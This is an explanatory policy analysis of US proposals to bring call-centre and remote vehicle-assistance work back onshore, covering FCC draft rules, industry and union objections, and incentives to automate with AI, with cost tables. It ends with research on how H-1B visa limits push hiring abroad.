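Supporters of these rules argue that Americans have little control over what happens in a foreign office. California can suspend a licence it has issued, and an employer can enrol its drivers in a programme that reports changes in their driving records. Neither works for someone who has only a Philippine licence. This is a good reason to regulate remote driving, where the person's skill directly determines whether a car hits someone, but a weaker reason to regulate remote assistance. The agent who misjudged the school bus in Austin was in Michigan, so being in the United States did not prevent that mistake.

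Data security is a stronger argument for bringing call-centre work back. The FCC points out that staff at foreign call centres have stolen customers' details and sold them to criminals. It also says Americans lost $1.3 billion to call-centre fraud in 2023, but expects that a very large share of this came from centres that exist only to run scams. Moving legitimate call-centre work to the US would not close those centres.

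The evidence on quality is mixed. The FCC relies on complaints from customers who could not understand foreign agents. CTIA, which represents wireless companies, replied that customers are at least as satisfied with offshore centres. One company told another trade group that its offshore agents solved customers' problems 12% more often than its American ones, according to National Law Review's *THESE CALL CENTERS ARE SECURE* (2026). But the company is unnamed, and it may send its hardest calls to Americans, which would make the offshore agents look better than they are.

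Then there are the jobs. The FCC lists average yearly pay for customer service representatives from the job site Indeed, with a second, official figure for the United States:

| Country | Average yearly pay |
|---|---|
| India | $2,904 |
| Philippines | $5,115 |
| Mexico | $16,252 |
| United States (official figure) | $46,372 |
| United States (Indeed) | $66,809 |

An American therefore earns at least nine times as much as a Filipino in the same job. Because of that gap, a law might be necessary to bring the work back, and companies would try hard to avoid hiring Americans.

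### Objections from companies, unions and Manila

CTIA, the wireless industry's trade group, estimates that a requirement to handle 70% of calls in the United States would cost wireless companies more than $6.3 billion over three years, and more than $1.8 billion a year after that. Crenshaw (2026) reports the estimate in a filing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group. CTIA wants the cost to look high, but its figure gives a rough idea of how many jobs are at stake. Replacing a Filipino worker with an American costs about $41,000 a year in extra pay. If the whole $1.8 billion went on extra pay, it would cover about 44,000 American jobs. Spending on benefits and office space would reduce that number, perhaps by half.

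Even 22,000 jobs would equal a fifth of the customer service jobs the United States has lost since 2023. That would be a substantial return of work from one industry, if companies respond by hiring people.

The Chamber's main objection is legal. Crenshaw argues that Congress never gave the commission power over where companies locate their staff, and that courts expect Congress to give clear instructions before an agency makes a decision this costly. America First Legal, a conservative group, defended the plan on national security grounds, but Crenshaw replies that a general reference to national defence in the commission's founding law does not create new powers. INCOMPAS (2026), which represents smaller telecoms companies and AI infrastructure firms, also disputes the commission's authority and expects consumers to pay more. If the commission adopts the rules, a court may well decide whether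 they stand.

The Communications Workers of America criticised the plan, although many of the union's members work in call centres. It called the English requirement a "xenophobic strawman" and blamed poor service on working conditions, citing a 2017 study that found AT&T's agents in the Philippines earning $1.60 to $2.05 an hour. Broadband Breakfast's *Telecom Industry Opposes FCC Proposal to Onshore Call Centers* (2026) reports that the union also feared the commission was encouraging companies to replace agents with AI. The union has endorsed the Keep Call Centers bill, which deals with AI directly. Claro, a phone company in Puerto Rico, objected to the English requirement because most of its customers speak Spanish.

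Rules like these would hurt workers in the Philippines and India even if they created few jobs in the United States. The Manila Bulletin editorial *Protect IT-BPM’s global edge* (2026) supports the Philippine government's efforts to resist the American proposals. The Star's *US plans to curb the call centre industry* (2026) describes both countries preparing to fight the plans and a Philippine outsourcing executive who fears a difficult time. Newsbytes.PH's *IBPAP forms coalition to seek new investors beyond US market* (2026) reports that IBPAP, the Philippine trade association, has joined banks, property developers and investment agencies to look for clients outside the United States.

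Foreign governments could retaliate. India and the Philippines buy software, cloud computing and AI from American companies, and could tax or restrict those services. The FCC appears to expect a trade dispute, since it cites an exception in the General Agreement on Trade in Services that lets countries protect personal data. That exception fits the rule on passwords much better than it fits a cap on calls about broken routers.

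### Would companies hire Americans or use AI?

None of these measures is in force yet, so there are no results to examine, but their wording and companies' costs suggest what would happen if they took effect.

The FCC's draft limits the share of calls handled by "customer representatives located outside of the United States". An AI agent presumably doesn't count as one, so a company could meet the cap by giving calls to AI. The table shows what a company might do with 100 calls under a 30% cap, using the earlier example's prices of $8 for a worker at home, $2 for one abroad and $0.50 for AI. It assumes that the company pays for the AI only when it completes a call.

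| Response | AI | People abroad | People at home | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cap | 0 | 80 | 20 | $320 |
| Moves 50 calls home | 0 | 30 | 70 | $620 |
| Gives 50 calls to AI, and all calls count | 50 | 30 | 20 | $245 |
| Gives 50 calls to AI, and only calls handled by people count | 50 | 15 | 35 | $335 |
| Gives 90 calls to AI, and only calls handled by people count | 90 | 3 | 7 | $107 |

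If AI calls count towards the total, as the draft seems to allow, the company can comply without hiring anyone and saves money. If only calls handled by people count, the cap brings some work back to America when AI can handle half the calls. Once AI can handle 90 of every 100 calls, Americans handle seven, down from 20 at the start.

Automation would spread even without a cap, but a location rule gives companies a stronger reason to automate. In the earlier example, AI that hands over 10% of cases to people saves an all-offshore service $1.30 a case. If the law requires all human work to be done at home, a case costs $8 without AI and $1.30 with it, so the saving rises to $6.70, about five times as much. Reducing the number of cases that AI hands over also saves four times as much.

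If a company already uses AI with offshore workers as backup, a strict rule would bring the backup jobs home, though there would be few of them. Waymo is in roughly this position. Forcing it to move 35 posts from the Philippines would create about 150 American jobs, and would also give it a stronger reason to build cars that rarely need help.

Some call-centre managers expect more automation too. The head of Sanas, the accent-software company, warned that the FCC's plan would increase automation, according to Smart Customer Service's *FCC Advances Contact Center Onshoring Initiative*. Sanas would lose customers if the calls moved back to the United States. But the commission itself asks whether companies could save on staff by using AI alongside their representatives.

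The rule on sensitive data could protect people's jobs better than the cap does. The draft requires a "customer representative located within the United States" to handle password resets and card details. If software does not count as a representative, a person would have to do this work however good AI became. If the commission decides that software on an American server does count, the rule would no longer protect these jobs. The commission seems not to have decided, since it has asked companies whether people or automated systems now send security codes.

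The measures differ in how they treat AI:

| Measure | Status | What has to be in the US, or costs more abroad | Does it restrict AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1246 | Law, in force from July 2028 | Remote drivers | No, the June text defines drivers as people |
| BUILD America 250 Act | Approved by a House committee | Remote and backup drivers, dispatchers of trucks | Not by the location rule, which concerns people |
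| FCC rules | Proposed | Most telecoms calls, and all sensitive ones | Perhaps, for sensitive data |
| Keep Call Centers in America Act | Introduced | New call-centre moves abroad lead to penalties | Companies must tell customers when they use it |
| HIRE Act | Introduced | Payments to foreign persons for services | Foreign suppliers' AI could be taxed, but not American suppliers' |

The HIRE Act would favour American AI over both foreign workers and foreign AI. An American retailer that replaced its contractor in Bangalore with software from San Francisco would escape the tax, so the spending would return to the United States without the jobs. The tax would not bring back the jobs of people who take over cases from the AI either. If they took over 10% of cases, the average cost per case after corporate tax would be about $0.65 with those workers abroad, compared with $1.03 with them in the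 United States.

The clearest case of call-centre work returning to the United States happened without any such law. Charter, a cable company, told the commission that it had moved all its customer service onshore after buying two competitors in 2016. It is also buying Cox, another cable company, and plans to bring Cox's customer service back within 18 months of completing the purchase. Broadband Breakfast also reports that Charter wants an exemption from the rules for companies that serve customers entirely from the United States. The commission reviews mergers between cable companies, so Charter has an interest in pleasing it. Political pressure may therefore bring some jobs home before any rule does, though Charter's promise does not show how many people it will employ once AI answers more of the calls.

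### Limits on skilled immigration

Some American politicians are trying to stop work from leaving, but US immigration rules may be pushing it out. Companies that want to employ an Indian engineer in California usually need an H-1B visa, a temporary permit for skilled workers. If they cannot get one, they can employ the same engineer in Bangalore.

In *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, the economist Britta Glennon tested whether limits on skilled immigration lead companies to hire more people abroad. She combined visa records with data on American multinationals and their foreign offices. In 2004, the yearly limit on new H-1B visas fell from 195,000 to 65,000, and companies that had relied heavily on these visas expanded employment abroad by more than companies that had not. Other changes in the technology industry could have coincided with the lower limit,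 so she also used the visa lotteries of 2007 and 2008, when the government received too many applications and chose among them at random. Companies that lost out in the lotteries hired more people abroad.

The growth was mainly in India, China and Canada. India and China have many of the engineers the companies wanted to hire, while Canada admits skilled immigrants more easily and is close to American headquarters. The most international companies hired about 0.9 people abroad for every visa they were refused. Other companies hired far fewer per refused visa, presumably because it isn't worth opening a foreign office for one engineer.

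These results suggest that a visa limit aimed at protecting American jobs can send some of them abroad, along with work the visa holder would have created for colleagues nearby. The results come from a time when a company that lost an engineer had to find another. Companies can now also use an AI coding agent for part of the work, so the same restriction might create fewer jobs in Bangalore today.

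In September 2025, President Trump imposed a much harsher restriction, ordering employers to pay $100,000 for each new H-1B worker coming from abroad. The order was initially for 12 months. The fee alone is more than twice the average yearly pay of an American customer service representative, so the visa is impractical for all but the best-paid jobs. Glennon's findings imply that large multinationals would respond by expanding in India and Canada.

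The recovery in hiring at India's largest technology companies since April 2026 is consistent with this, but it is weak evidence. These companies have long used H-1B visas to place staff with American clients, and the fee gives them a reason to do more of the work from India. But their headcounts exclude foreign companies' own offices in India, where Glennon's results suggest the effect would be strongest.

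The fee and the HIRE Act would also work against each other. The fee makes it expensive to bring an Indian engineer to the United States, and the Act would make it expensive to employ the engineer in India. A company facing both could hire an American, but it could also pay an American supplier for AI, which neither measure makes more expensive.
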